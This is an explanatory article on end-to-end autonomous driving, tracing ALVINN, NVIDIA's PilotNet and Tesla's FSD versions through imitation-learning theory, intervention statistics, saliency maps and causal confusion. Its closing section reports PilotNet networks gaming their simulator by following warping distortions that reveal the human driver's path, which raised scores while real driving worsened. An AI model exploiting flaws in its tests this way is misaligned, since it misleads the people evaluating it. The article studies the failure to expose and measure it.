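# End-to-end autonomous driving from ALVINN and PilotNet to Tesla FSD v12

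## How did ALVINN and PilotNet learn to steer from camera images?

In end-to-end driving, one neural network, trained as a whole, turns sensor input into steering commands or a path for the car to follow, with no hand-written rules in between. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the output is close to a desired answer. The approach dates from the late 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN. The chipmaker NVIDIA took it up again in 2015 with PilotNet, and Tesla brought it to customers' cars with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software.

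The older alternative is a modular stack, which splits driving software into separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, joined by interfaces that engineers define. To keep the car in its lane, one program finds the painted lines in the camera image and passes on their positions, another computes a path midway between them, and a controller works out the steering angle that holds the car to that path. Because engineers decided beforehand to rely on lines, the first program may have nothing to pass on where the paint has worn away, even if a person could easily see the edge of the grass. An end-to-end network takes in the image and outputs a steering command without being told to look for lines. Training ties its output to whatever in the picture went along with the right steering, whether that was paint, a kerb or a row of parked cars.

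The correct steering for each image usually comes from a human driver. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce what the driver did in the same situation, so a camera and a steering-wheel sensor are enough to collect hours of training data. Much of the work on both ALVINN and PilotNet went into addressing a flaw in this method.

### ALVINN

ALVINN stands for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1989), described a network that steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van carrying several computers. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, in the blue band because road and roadside contrast most there, plus an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder. One further input carried over from the previous image whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, each of which computes a weighted combination of all of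 them, and the hidden units fed 45 steering outputs that ran from sharp left to sharp right. (A 46th output supplied the light-or-dark signal.)

This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, with varied lighting and viewpoints, rather than by copying a human driver. For each image, Pomerleau could calculate the correct steering curve, the one that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two output units of the correct answer on about 90 percent of new computer-generated roads. It then drove the van along a real 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional vision program from the same university drove the course twice as fast, but on a more powerful computer. Pomerleau stressed that the network saved labour, since half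 an hour of training reached a level that had taken the university's vision groups many months of programming and tuning. That comparison leaves out the work of writing the program that generated the road images.

Relying on drawn roads soon limited ALVINN's training. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) that producing them took about six hours of computer time, that a network trained on gentle drawn curves failed at a sharp real one, and that multi-lane roads would need an image generator too complex to be practical. So the 1991 version learned from a person driving the Navlab at about 4 mph. The program paired each camera image with the driver's current steering direction, and five minutes of driving was enough to train the network.

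The network had also shrunk, to 960 inputs (all from the one image), 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. That makes 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, excluding the constant bias added at each unit. The network processed 25 images a second and drove at up to 20 mph, the van's mechanical limit. Separate networks, each trained for one kind of road, followed a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a stretch.

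Pomerleau trained the network to represent a steering direction as a hill of activity across its 30 output units, peaking at the correct direction. The target for a unit d units from the peak was exp(−d²/10). If the correct direction fell halfway between two units, for example, the targets were 0.98 for those two (d = 0.5), 0.80 for their outer neighbours (d = 1.5) and 0.54 for the next pair out (d = 2.5). To steer, the program found the most active unit and took the centre of mass of the hill around it, which in this example is the midpoint of the two central units. The van could therefore follow directions that no single unit represented. The hill also made training easier, because the targets shifted only slightly when the road shifted slightly in the picture, whereas targets with one unit on and the rest off would change abruptly.

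### Why copying good driving is not enough

A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of competent driving contains almost no images of the road from the verge and almost no examples of steering back. The network's steering is never perfect, and a small error moves the van a little to one side. The next image then differs a little from the training images, the next command is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. Researchers now call this effect compounding error. Pomerleau wrote in 1989 that a network needs examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving.

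*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a trained network can perform when its errors compound. Suppose a task has T successive decisions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the network chooses differently from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The network's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, whereas one would expect about Tε if errors did not lead to further errors.

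At 25 images a second, ALVINN makes 1,000 decisions in 40 seconds of driving. With an error rate of one in 10,000, independent errors would average 0.1 per run, or one bad decision in ten runs, but the bound allows 100 per run. The chance of a first error is at most 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1, and after that error the network may be in unfamiliar territory and err at every remaining step, up to 1,000 of them. Multiplying 0.1 by 1,000 gives 100. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

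This bound is a worst case, and a car in a wide lane has room to wander, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the bound is tight, meaning that copying does this badly on some tasks. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the half-trained network drive, records what the expert would have done in each resulting situation, and adds those answers to the training data. Where an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the extra error then grows only in proportion to T. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that in a racing video game, plain copying left the track three or four times a lap, while DAgger soon almost never did with the same number of examples. The procedure is less attractive on a public road because a half-trained network has to drive the car.

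Later theory is more pessimistic about steering. The 2010 theorem counts disagreements with the expert, but a steering angle is continuous, so a network almost never matches it exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for smooth, deterministic networks the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out small disturbances by themselves. They also prove that simple copying works with limited compounding if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations.

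ALVINN needed training examples that showed how to steer back to the centre of the road. Pomerleau's group first considered having the driver swerve on purpose. Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that someone would have had to switch learning off during every swerve away from the centre and on again for the return, and that swerving in traffic is dangerous. Instead, the group used software to make 14 altered copies of each camera image. In the 1991 version, these copies showed the road as it would look from seven positions to the left and seven to the right, 25 centimetres apart. A later version chose the shifts at random and added rotations.

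The correct answer for each copy was to steer along the arc that leads back to the driver's path a fixed distance ahead. If driving straight for a lookahead distance l would leave the van d metres from that target point, the arc has radius r = (l² + d²)/2d. For a van one metre off a straight path, with a lookahead distance of 20 metres, the radius is about 200 metres, which is a gentle correction. The 1991 version used about 50 camera images from a five-minute drive, so making 14 copies of each produced about 700 examples of returning to the centre, even if the driver never left it.

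In a small experiment on 100 metres of one bicycle path, Pomerleau compared three networks that differed only in how he arranged their training data. The first, trained only on the raw images, drove off the right-hand side after finishing its training on a long right turn. The second, trained with shifted and rotated copies as well, followed the whole stretch, but averaged 28.9 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. For the third, he added a buffer of 200 earlier images so that the latest bend would not dominate the training, which cut these figures to 2.7 and 14.8 centimetres. In a separate test on the same path, with fewer fallen leaves, the standard deviation was 7.2 centimetres for the network and 5.5 for a human driver.

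Shifting an image to make a copy left a blank strip along one edge, and an early method of filling the strip smeared the painted line sideways. The smear's length correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove badly on real images, which had no smear. A more realistic fill cut the steering error by 37 percent on 100 test images. Another network, trained on an ill-defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, swerved from side to side when driving the road in the opposite direction, because the ditch was now on the left.

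By 1992 ALVINN had a faster vehicle, and Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reported that a network trained on two miles of highway had driven 21.2 miles at up to 55 mph. A different program, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles on a 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Popular histories, such as the web article *The Neural Network That Drove Across America*, often mistakenly credit ALVINN with that trip. Todd Jochem, who made the trip with Pomerleau, recalls in Jalopnik's *They Drove Cross-Country In An Autonomous Minivan Without GPS. In 1995* that Pomerleau had abandoned ALVINN because of its limits in training speed and performance and had written RALPH from scratch early in 1995.

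RALPH, which steered the van on the most famous drive in ALVINN's story, was built by the man who had built ALVINN, but it used hand-designed steps rather than an end-to-end network. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler* splits steering into sampling the image, finding the curvature of the road, and finding the van's offset from the lane centre. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the institute's page on the trip.

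### PilotNet

A project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA revived the idea, starting in 2003. It produced DAVE, a radio-controlled car that learned to avoid obstacles from recordings of a human operator. DAVE crashed about every 20 metres in difficult surroundings. Two of its builders joined NVIDIA in 2015. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes their new group's network, first called DAVE-2 and later PilotNet, which steered a full-sized car on public roads.

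Data collection for PilotNet resembled ALVINN's on a larger scale. Three cameras behind the windscreen had recorded about 72 hours of normal human driving by March 2016, in sun, rain, snow and fog. The outer cameras captured the view from left and right of centre. Software simulated the views from positions in between, and with the car rotated, by warping the nearest camera's image as though the ground were flat. The training label for each warped image was the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

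The rotated images turned out to be essential. Before NVIDIA had a car that a computer could steer, the group tried a network on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for some tens of metres and then wandered off. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the network could correct for being too far to one side but not for pointing the wrong way, and adding rotated images fixed this.

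PilotNet learned to predict 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, but 1/r is zero. It is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. Training minimised the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's 1/r and the recorded or corrected value. The network normalised each image in a fixed step, then passed it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers to produce a single output. The convolutional layers slid small filters across the image, so the same weights could detect an edge wherever it appeared. PilotNet had about 250,000 parameters, roughly fifty times as many as ALVINN's 1991 network.

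Bojarski and colleagues argued in 2016 that such a system would eventually outperform a modular one, because training adjusts every stage for the final result, while engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly for being easy to understand. They offered this as an expectation and ran no comparison with a modular stack. What they could show was that early layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road although no one had ever labelled a road edge for them. (Later work on saliency maps, pictures marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output, took this further.)

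They measured driving first in simulation. The simulator played recorded video, warped each frame to match where the network's own steering would have put the car, and fed the result back to the network. This makes it a closed-loop test: the system's actions change what it receives next, so drift can build up as it would on a road. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted one intervention, a moment when a human would have had to take over, and put the car back. Each intervention cost six seconds:

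autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed seconds) × 100

A score of 98 percent on this formula means that the human takes over every five minutes on average, since each intervention counts as six seconds, which is 2 percent of 300 seconds.

PilotNet became known for road tests in which it steered the car for 98 percent of the driving time on a typical trip from the NVIDIA office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands. That figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also doesn't show how often the driver took over, since one manual stretch of 36 seconds in half an hour gives the same 98 percent as six stretches of six seconds. On ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, the car needed no intervention. In all these drives, the network only steered, and the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control handled the speed.

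Performance depended heavily on familiar surroundings. For a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the group trained the network on the demonstration course in unusually rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when the organisers changed the fences and banners around the track, it failed to stay in its lane. The group fixed both problems by retraining the network on the spot with new recordings.

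By mid-2020 the group had switched to a simpler measure, the mean distance between required takeovers. Early PilotNet averaged about 10 km in the centre lane of the Garden State Parkway. The 2020 version, still with a single front camera and no lidar, radar or maps, averaged about 500 km on highways. At a steady 100 km/h, those distances take six minutes and five hours, equivalent to 98.3 and 99.97 percent on the old formula. Bojarski and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and cleaner data, and to a way of keeping more detail in the far part of the image, which alone raised the distance by about half. A fleet of specially equipped Fords recorded the data, whereas Tesla would use its customers' cars.

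The 500 km figure leaves out places where highways split or merge, where a driver has to make a decision. The group's chart of progress over the years also comes from its simulator, which for a time in 2019 gave higher scores to networks that exploited flaws in the warped images. The group's main evidence from real roads is one trip from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 km, partly at night and in heavy rain, with a single highway intervention. That is impressive for one camera, but one intervention is too few to estimate an average precisely. If interventions occur at random, a system that averaged 300 km between them would still have one or none on such a trip about 7 percent of the time.

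### From a steering angle to a path

The 2020 PilotNet replaced the steering command with a trajectory, the path the car should follow, given as 100 points one metre apart. A separate controller turned the wheel to follow it. One reason for the change was that the same steering angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on their build, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road, so a car steered by angle alone may not stay centred. Engineers also cannot tell from the current angle where the car will be heading a second later, and the angle is hard to combine with a warning from an obstacle detector. A path can be checked against a map or another system's list of obstacles before the car follows it. The network produced seven paths at once: one for staying in the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to either side, and two for taking the left or right branch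 at a split. An outside navigation system picked one.

Outputting a path instead of a steering angle stretches the label "end-to-end". A steering angle is the software's last decision before the motor on the steering column turns, whereas software must still convert a path into steering. Bojarski and colleagues still contrast PilotNet with the modular approach because a single network runs from pixels to path with no human-designed interface inside it. By the definition used here, PilotNet is end-to-end only as far as the path. By then, separate parts of the system chose the manoeuvre and followed the path.

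The change to the network's training targets was more fundamental. At first, the targets were the paths that human drivers had taken. Combined with the warped images, these led to poor driving on the road, so the group replaced them with the centre line of the lane, computed from lane edges that human labellers had marked on the recordings. The human driver still chose the lane, but the network no longer copied how that person drove within it, so this was imitation learning only in a loose sense. The network now learned to predict the position of the lane, which the 2016 paper had given as its example of an intermediate goal picked for human convenience.

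## What did Tesla change in FSD v12, and did it drive better?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads, but customers must supervise it. Version 11, the last before the switch to end-to-end driving, already used neural networks to find lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in images from the car's eight cameras. Rules largely determined what the car did next, such as stopping at a red light or staying between the lane markings. Engineers had written these rules in hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code.

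*Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, describes how a network began to take over the decisions as well. In late 2022 the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff was working on a "neural network path planner", which learned from recordings of customers' driving and helped the rules choose the car's path. By April 2023 Shroff's team had a car that ran with a bare minimum of hand-written rules. It drove Musk around Palo Alto for 25 minutes without him touching the wheel, though he tapped the accelerator a couple of times when the car was too cautious. The team had found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips, whereas ALVINN had needed five minutes of driving to learn to follow just one kind of road.

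### From the demonstration to version 15

In August 2023, Musk live-streamed a drive using FSD version 12. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported his claim that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 "basically none of that". Musk said that no line of code defined a roundabout, yet the car waited at one for two other cars to pass. It also almost ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

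Version 12 began to reach customers in early 2024, as Chen reported in *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*. Tesla described it in one sentence of the release notes, which Tesla North reproduced in *2024.15.15 Release Notes* (2024). Tesla said that "a single end-to-end neural network" trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for driving on city streets.

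Tesla used the older software on highways until autumn 2024. It first shipped end-to-end highway driving on the Cybertruck, according to the news site Electrek. Version 13 followed at the end of November and could drive from one parking space to another, Teslarati reported. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 14's network is roughly 30 times the size of version 12's, and that Tesla added microphones so that it could respond to sirens. Version 15, the latest, went to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026, with a wider release planned for December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026).

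Tesla has published no paper on version 12, so outsiders must infer much of its design. Tesla may have trained one network from scratch, or it may have joined Shroff's planner to version 11's perception networks, trained them together, and called the result a single network. Isaacson describes the planner as a new layer on the older system, which makes the second possibility plausible, but his account covers a stage before version 12 reached customers.

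Tesla's accounts differ on what the network outputs. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), said in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the network produces the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, instead refers to a "driving trajectory" that comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization". Either would count as end-to-end driving as defined here.

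### Elluswamy's case for one network

In the same talk, Elluswamy explained why Tesla had given up its modular design, which he agreed was much easier to debug. One reason was that engineers struggle to write human preferences as code. A car that brakes too early for an obstacle is annoyingly slow, while one that brakes too late has to brake hard, which makes the passengers uncomfortable. The right moment depends on the speed and the situation, and few drivers could give a formula for it, even though they judge it easily.

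Elluswamy's example of a harder judgement is a large puddle covering the car's side of the road. The car can drive through the water or briefly enter the oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane is normally sensible, but here the road ahead is visibly empty, so going round is obviously better.

A conventional planner would score each path and take the better one. Suppose going round the puddle takes four seconds, the car is moving at 10 metres per second, and an oncoming car might be doing 15. The two would close 100 metres in that time, so the planner needs to know that well over 100 metres of road are empty. Code can handle this calculation, but it is much harder to specify how bad a puddle is compared with a small remaining chance of meeting another car, and then to do the same for geese, fallen branches and everything else that might be in the way.

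The example also illustrates Elluswamy's complaint that the interface between perception and planning loses information. If the perception module reports only vehicles and lane lines, the planner gets no information about water on the road. If it reports no oncoming vehicles but leaves out how far ahead the cameras could see, the planner cannot distinguish an empty road from one hidden from view. Engineers can add each missing item to the interface, but they have to think of it first.

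End-to-end training has no such fixed list. It passes the error in the final driving command back through every layer to the camera input, Elluswamy explained in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. If the drivers in the clips steered around puddles, the early layers adjust until they pick up whatever distinguishes water from dry road. Elluswamy added that a single network takes a predictable time to make each decision, whereas the time branching code takes can vary with the situation. He also expects the network to handle a growing number of rare events as data and computing power increase, without anyone writing a rule for each.

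Preferences are hard to code, which is a good reason to learn them from data, but that doesn't require a single network. Shroff's planner learned from human driving while still working alongside rules. The argument about interfaces is stronger and more specific to end-to-end driving.

The network may also learn the wrong lesson from the clips. The blogger qwagrox objects that it might merely connect dark, shiny patches with swerving, and then swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid a sheet of black plastic. Elluswamy acknowledged this kind of danger. By his estimate, 30 seconds of input can amount to two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, which the network must reduce to about two, for steering and acceleration. Even ALVINN, with fewer than a thousand inputs, learned to steer by a smear at the edge of the image. Elluswamy's answer is to choose the training data carefully from Tesla's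 fleet, which he said supplies far more than the company could store.

### Stop signs

Older versions of FSD had an explicit function for rolling through stop signs, which Tesla introduced in October 2020, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Consumer Reports explained that the car could pass through a four-way junction at up to 5.6 mph, but only if visibility was clear, every road into the junction had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

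A network that imitates drivers can learn their habit of not fully stopping at stop signs, and engineers can't remove that habit by disabling a function. In the August 2023 demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

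If 5 of 1,000 clips show drivers halting at a stop sign and the other 995 show drivers crossing the line at 5 mph, a network that minimises squared error, as PilotNet did, does best by predicting the average speed, 4.975 mph. If engineers keep only the five clips with a full stop, the average is zero, but they discard 199 of every 200 clips. At that rate, a million good examples would take 200 million recordings, or about 100 from each of the nearly two million Teslas on the road in 2023. That would be easy for Tesla to collect but very hard for a company with a small test fleet.

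Tesla selects its training clips. Shroff told Isaacson that the planner trained only on recordings in which a person had handled the situation well. Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Elluswamy also described automatic methods, including software that flags moments when the network's prediction differs from what happened. Choosing clips is still a way of setting rules, because engineers who want full stops must now treat rolling stops as bad examples instead of writing the rule into the code.

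Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 also learned from interventions by supervising drivers. That would be close to DAgger, since the driver's correction begins in a situation that the network itself got into.

Reinforcement learning can teach a network to drive in ways that human drivers don't. The network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training strengthens those that earn a high score, or reward. A reward could penalise every rolling stop, even if people often make them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a typical process in which imitation first produces a competent driver, and reinforcement learning then trains it on rare and dangerous situations, with rewards for safety margins and smoothness.

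Tesla has built a simulator for such practice, a neural network that generates the views from all eight cameras in response to the car's steering and braking. Elluswamy said it can learn from ordinary driving of any quality because it only has to predict how an action changes the view. Engineers can also replay an old failure in the simulator to see whether a newer driving network avoids it.

Tesla said reinforcement learning improved how version 14.3 handles small animals, according to release notes reprinted in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026). The company had focused the training on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety", but the notes included no measurements. Reinforcement learning also depends on a realistic simulator, and in 2019 PilotNet's simulator gave high scores to networks that exploited its flaws.

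### Did drivers intervene less often?

In 2023, Musk made miles between interventions the FSD team's main target and had every meeting start with the latest figure. Tesla does not publish the underlying figures. The main public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website that collects reports from volunteers. They log problems on the car's screen as they drive, according to Fortune (2025). The tracker separates critical disengagements, in which the driver takes over for safety, from those due to discomfort or impatience.

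In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth extracted the tracker's data in June 2026. The table shows the release with the most data for each major version.

| Release | Design | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4.4 | networks for seeing, mostly rules for deciding | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | end-to-end | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | end-to-end | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | end-to-end, much larger network | 1,051 |

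Measured by critical disengagements, version 12 was no better than version 11. Nebot and Berrio Perez say it drove more naturally, with fewer abrupt and hesitant manoeuvres, but a count of critical disengagements would largely leave that out. The clear gains came with versions 13 and 14. By then Tesla had changed much besides the basic design, including the network's size, the training data and the car's computer.

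The tracker's volunteers are not a random sample of drivers. They choose where to switch FSD on, and they differ in how soon they take over. The testing firm AMCI counted an intervention every 13 miles in its test of FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*, while the tracker showed 31 miles between disengagements of any kind for version 12.5.1.

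Roth partly avoided this problem by comparing each volunteer's results across versions. Among 23 people with usable data on both versions 12 and 13, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 3.7 percentage points on average. But the median change was zero, and only 11 of the 23 improved.

Early figures for a new release are especially unreliable. Electrek reported that version 12.5 started at 331 miles per critical disengagement, but this was based on only 1,591 miles of driving, or about five disengagements. If they occurred at random, the true average could have been anywhere from about 140 to 980 miles. The figure for version 12.5.1, based on more than 14,000 miles, was 174.

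Musk made a similar comparison in January 2025, writing "This is what exponential improvement looks like" about tracker data that showed highway miles per critical intervention rising from 85 in version 12.5 to 724 in version 13.2. Hetzner (2025) pointed out in the Fortune report *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing* that the city figure had risen only from 21 to 40 miles. The highway comparison also mixed two designs, because some 12.5 releases came before the switch to end-to-end highway driving at the end of September 2024. Version 13 also ran only on cars with Tesla's newer computer.

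The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Electrek put the average for all version 12.5 releases at 183 miles, counting city and highway driving together. An average cannot be higher than both of its parts, so the 85 and 21 miles must come from different drives or a different count. For version 13, Electrek's averages were 489 miles overall and 624 on highways. These are compatible with the city figure of 40 miles only if 98 percent of the driving was on highways, but Roth puts the city share of the tracker's miles at about 62 percent. The rise from 21 to 40 miles is therefore weak evidence that critical interventions in cities became less frequent.

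Tesla had promised that version 13 would go five to six times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. By Electrek's figures, it went about 2.7 times as far (489/183).

For version 15, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in its critical intervention rate. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company hasn't given the starting figure or the driving conditions. Roth's average across all version 14 releases was 1,950 miles between critical disengagements, so a 25-fold improvement would raise it to about 49,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the average is at least that high, volunteers would have to drive nearly 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement. According to Electrek, Elluswamy's standard for driving without supervision is about 700,000 miles between critical interventions, which is NHTSA's figure for the distance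 people drive between collisions. That standard is strict, since many critical interventions would not have ended in a crash.

All these figures compare one Tesla release with another, so they provide little evidence of whether an end-to-end system drives better than a modular one of the same generation. A fair closed-loop test would give both designs the same sensors, training data and routes. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular stacks by 2024 or 2025, but they report no such test.

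## Can engineers check why such a network acts, and how does Waymo's design differ?

Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb and the car fails to brake. In a modular stack, an engineer can check the log to see what the perception module reported. If the woman is missing from its list of objects, perception failed, and the team may need more training images of people in dark coats. If she is on the list but the prediction module predicted that she would wait, that module needs work. If it predicted that she would cross and the car kept going, the fault is in the planner.

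A single network may not be divided this way. Engineers can read every number in it, but none is labeled "pedestrian", and no clear boundary separates the layers that detect image features from those that determine the steering. After a failure, the team can add similar clips to the training data, retrain, and check whether the failure goes away, but they still won't know which other situations would have caused it.

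Even in a modular stack, the perception module is normally a neural network, so engineers can tell from the log that it missed the woman but not why. Knowing which module failed still greatly helps them decide what to repair and retest. NVIDIA's PilotNet group accepted losing some of this knowledge. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that high performance "inevitably comes at the price of fine-grained explainability", although they had built a tool to show which parts of the image their network relied on.

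### Saliency maps

Each of PilotNet's convolutional layers produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly each filter responded at each place in the image. To explain how PilotNet makes its steering decisions, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) combined these feature maps into a saliency map. Their method first averages the feature maps within each layer. It then enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the average from the layer before it and multiplies the two point by point. It keeps enlarging the product and multiplying it by the preceding layer's average until the result is as large as the camera image.

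Because the layers' responses are multiplied, a spot stays bright only if every layer responded there. In a two-layer example, the edge of the grass and a painted line on a pedestrian crossing might both score 0.9 in the lower layer, which responds to edges of any kind. If the deeper layer gives 0.8 for the grass and 0.1 for the crossing line, the products are 0.72 and 0.09, and the line almost disappears from the map. Similarly, PilotNet's actual maps highlighted lane markings and the lower parts of cars but left out a crossing line that ran across the direction of travel. They also highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the group knew, had never appeared in the training data.

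To test whether the highlighted parts controlled the steering, the group shifted only the brightest pixels and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways. In separate tests, they shifted only the rest of the image, then the whole image. They measured the median change in steering across 200 images. Shifting the highlighted parts changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest of the image had a much smaller effect.

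This is good evidence about PilotNet's steering in general, although a median can hide individual images in which the background mattered more. The method also uses only the convolutional layers, so the map doesn't reflect how the fully connected layers turn features into a steering command. Reversing the sign of the final output would make the car steer the wrong way without changing the map.

A bright patch also shows only where the network responded strongly, not how it interpreted what was there. On a street with no lane markings, PilotNet's map highlighted parked cars, which marked the edge of the road. A car about to pull out might be just as bright. If the woman at the kerb were highlighted, an engineer still wouldn't know whether the network had recognised her as a person who might cross.

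### Causal confusion

A network can also rely on something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn from the same drives. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after something else has started the braking.

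Testing the network on more recordings would not expose the mistake. Suppose the recordings contain ten images a second, and the light appears one image after the driver presses the pedal. If the driver brakes ten times in five minutes, a network that copies the light is wrong on the first image of each braking and the first image after the braking ends, which makes 20 errors in 3,000 images. It would score 99.3 percent on the recordings but would never brake when driving the car itself, because the light comes on only after the pedal is pressed.

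Covering the dashboard removes only one clue. Any information about the recent past gives a similar one, because a car that was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking now. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* cites an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with or without a record of the car's recent positions. The network with the record predicted human driving better. But when it drove, it covered 46 percent less distance than the network without the record, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the habit of repeating the previous action the copycat problem.

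As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any combination of its inputs switched off. They let different combinations drive, or ask an expert about situations where the combinations disagree, and keep the one that does best. This worked in simple control tasks and video games. But 20 inputs allow more than a million combinations, and a camera image isn't divided into inputs such as "brake light" and "pedestrian".

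Tesla's network takes in past video and the car's speed, so it could have the same problem. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy acknowledged that a network trained on a lot of human driving may do very well when tested against recordings and still drive the car badly.

### How PilotNet cheated in simulation

PilotNet made a similar mistake in practice, and the mistake raised its scores in simulation. In mid-2019, those scores were still rising, but the real car was becoming less stable on the road. The group got its first clue when networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator. The test accidentally included some recordings of lane changes, and the networks followed the human driver into the next lane.

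The simulator's images revealed the human driver's path. The simulator warped recorded images as if the world were flat, which distorted lampposts and other upright objects. The distortion depended on how far the simulated car had strayed from the recording car's path. The group had warped its training images in the same way and trained the networks to respond by returning to the human driver's path, so the networks learned to steer in the direction that reduced the distortion.

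In simulation, following the distortion led the networks back to a competent driver's path and earned a high score, but real roads had no distortion to follow. ALVINN's smeared line had caused the same kind of error, though PilotNet's clues could be much subtler. Even on artificial flat scenes, networks relied on traces in the pixels that people cannot see. The group had unintentionally made the problem worse by picking the designs that scored highest in simulation, which favoured networks that were good at exploiting these clues.

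To measure the effect, Bojarski and colleagues recorded the same route on the Garden State Parkway twice. The driver kept close to the left edge of the lane the first time and close to the right edge of the same lane the second time. A network guided by the road should hold the same position in both simulations, while one guided by distortions will drift left in the first and right in the second. If the driver was equally far off centre both times, the group's formula simplifies to:

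score = (distance between the network's two average positions / distance between the driver's two average positions) × 100

If the driver averaged 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right, the two positions are 2 metres apart. A network that averaged 0.5 metres left and then 0.5 metres right has positions 1 metre apart and scores 50 percent. Because the formula measures cheating and not the quality of the driving, a network that was 0.3 metres too far left both times would still have positions 2 metres apart and would score zero.

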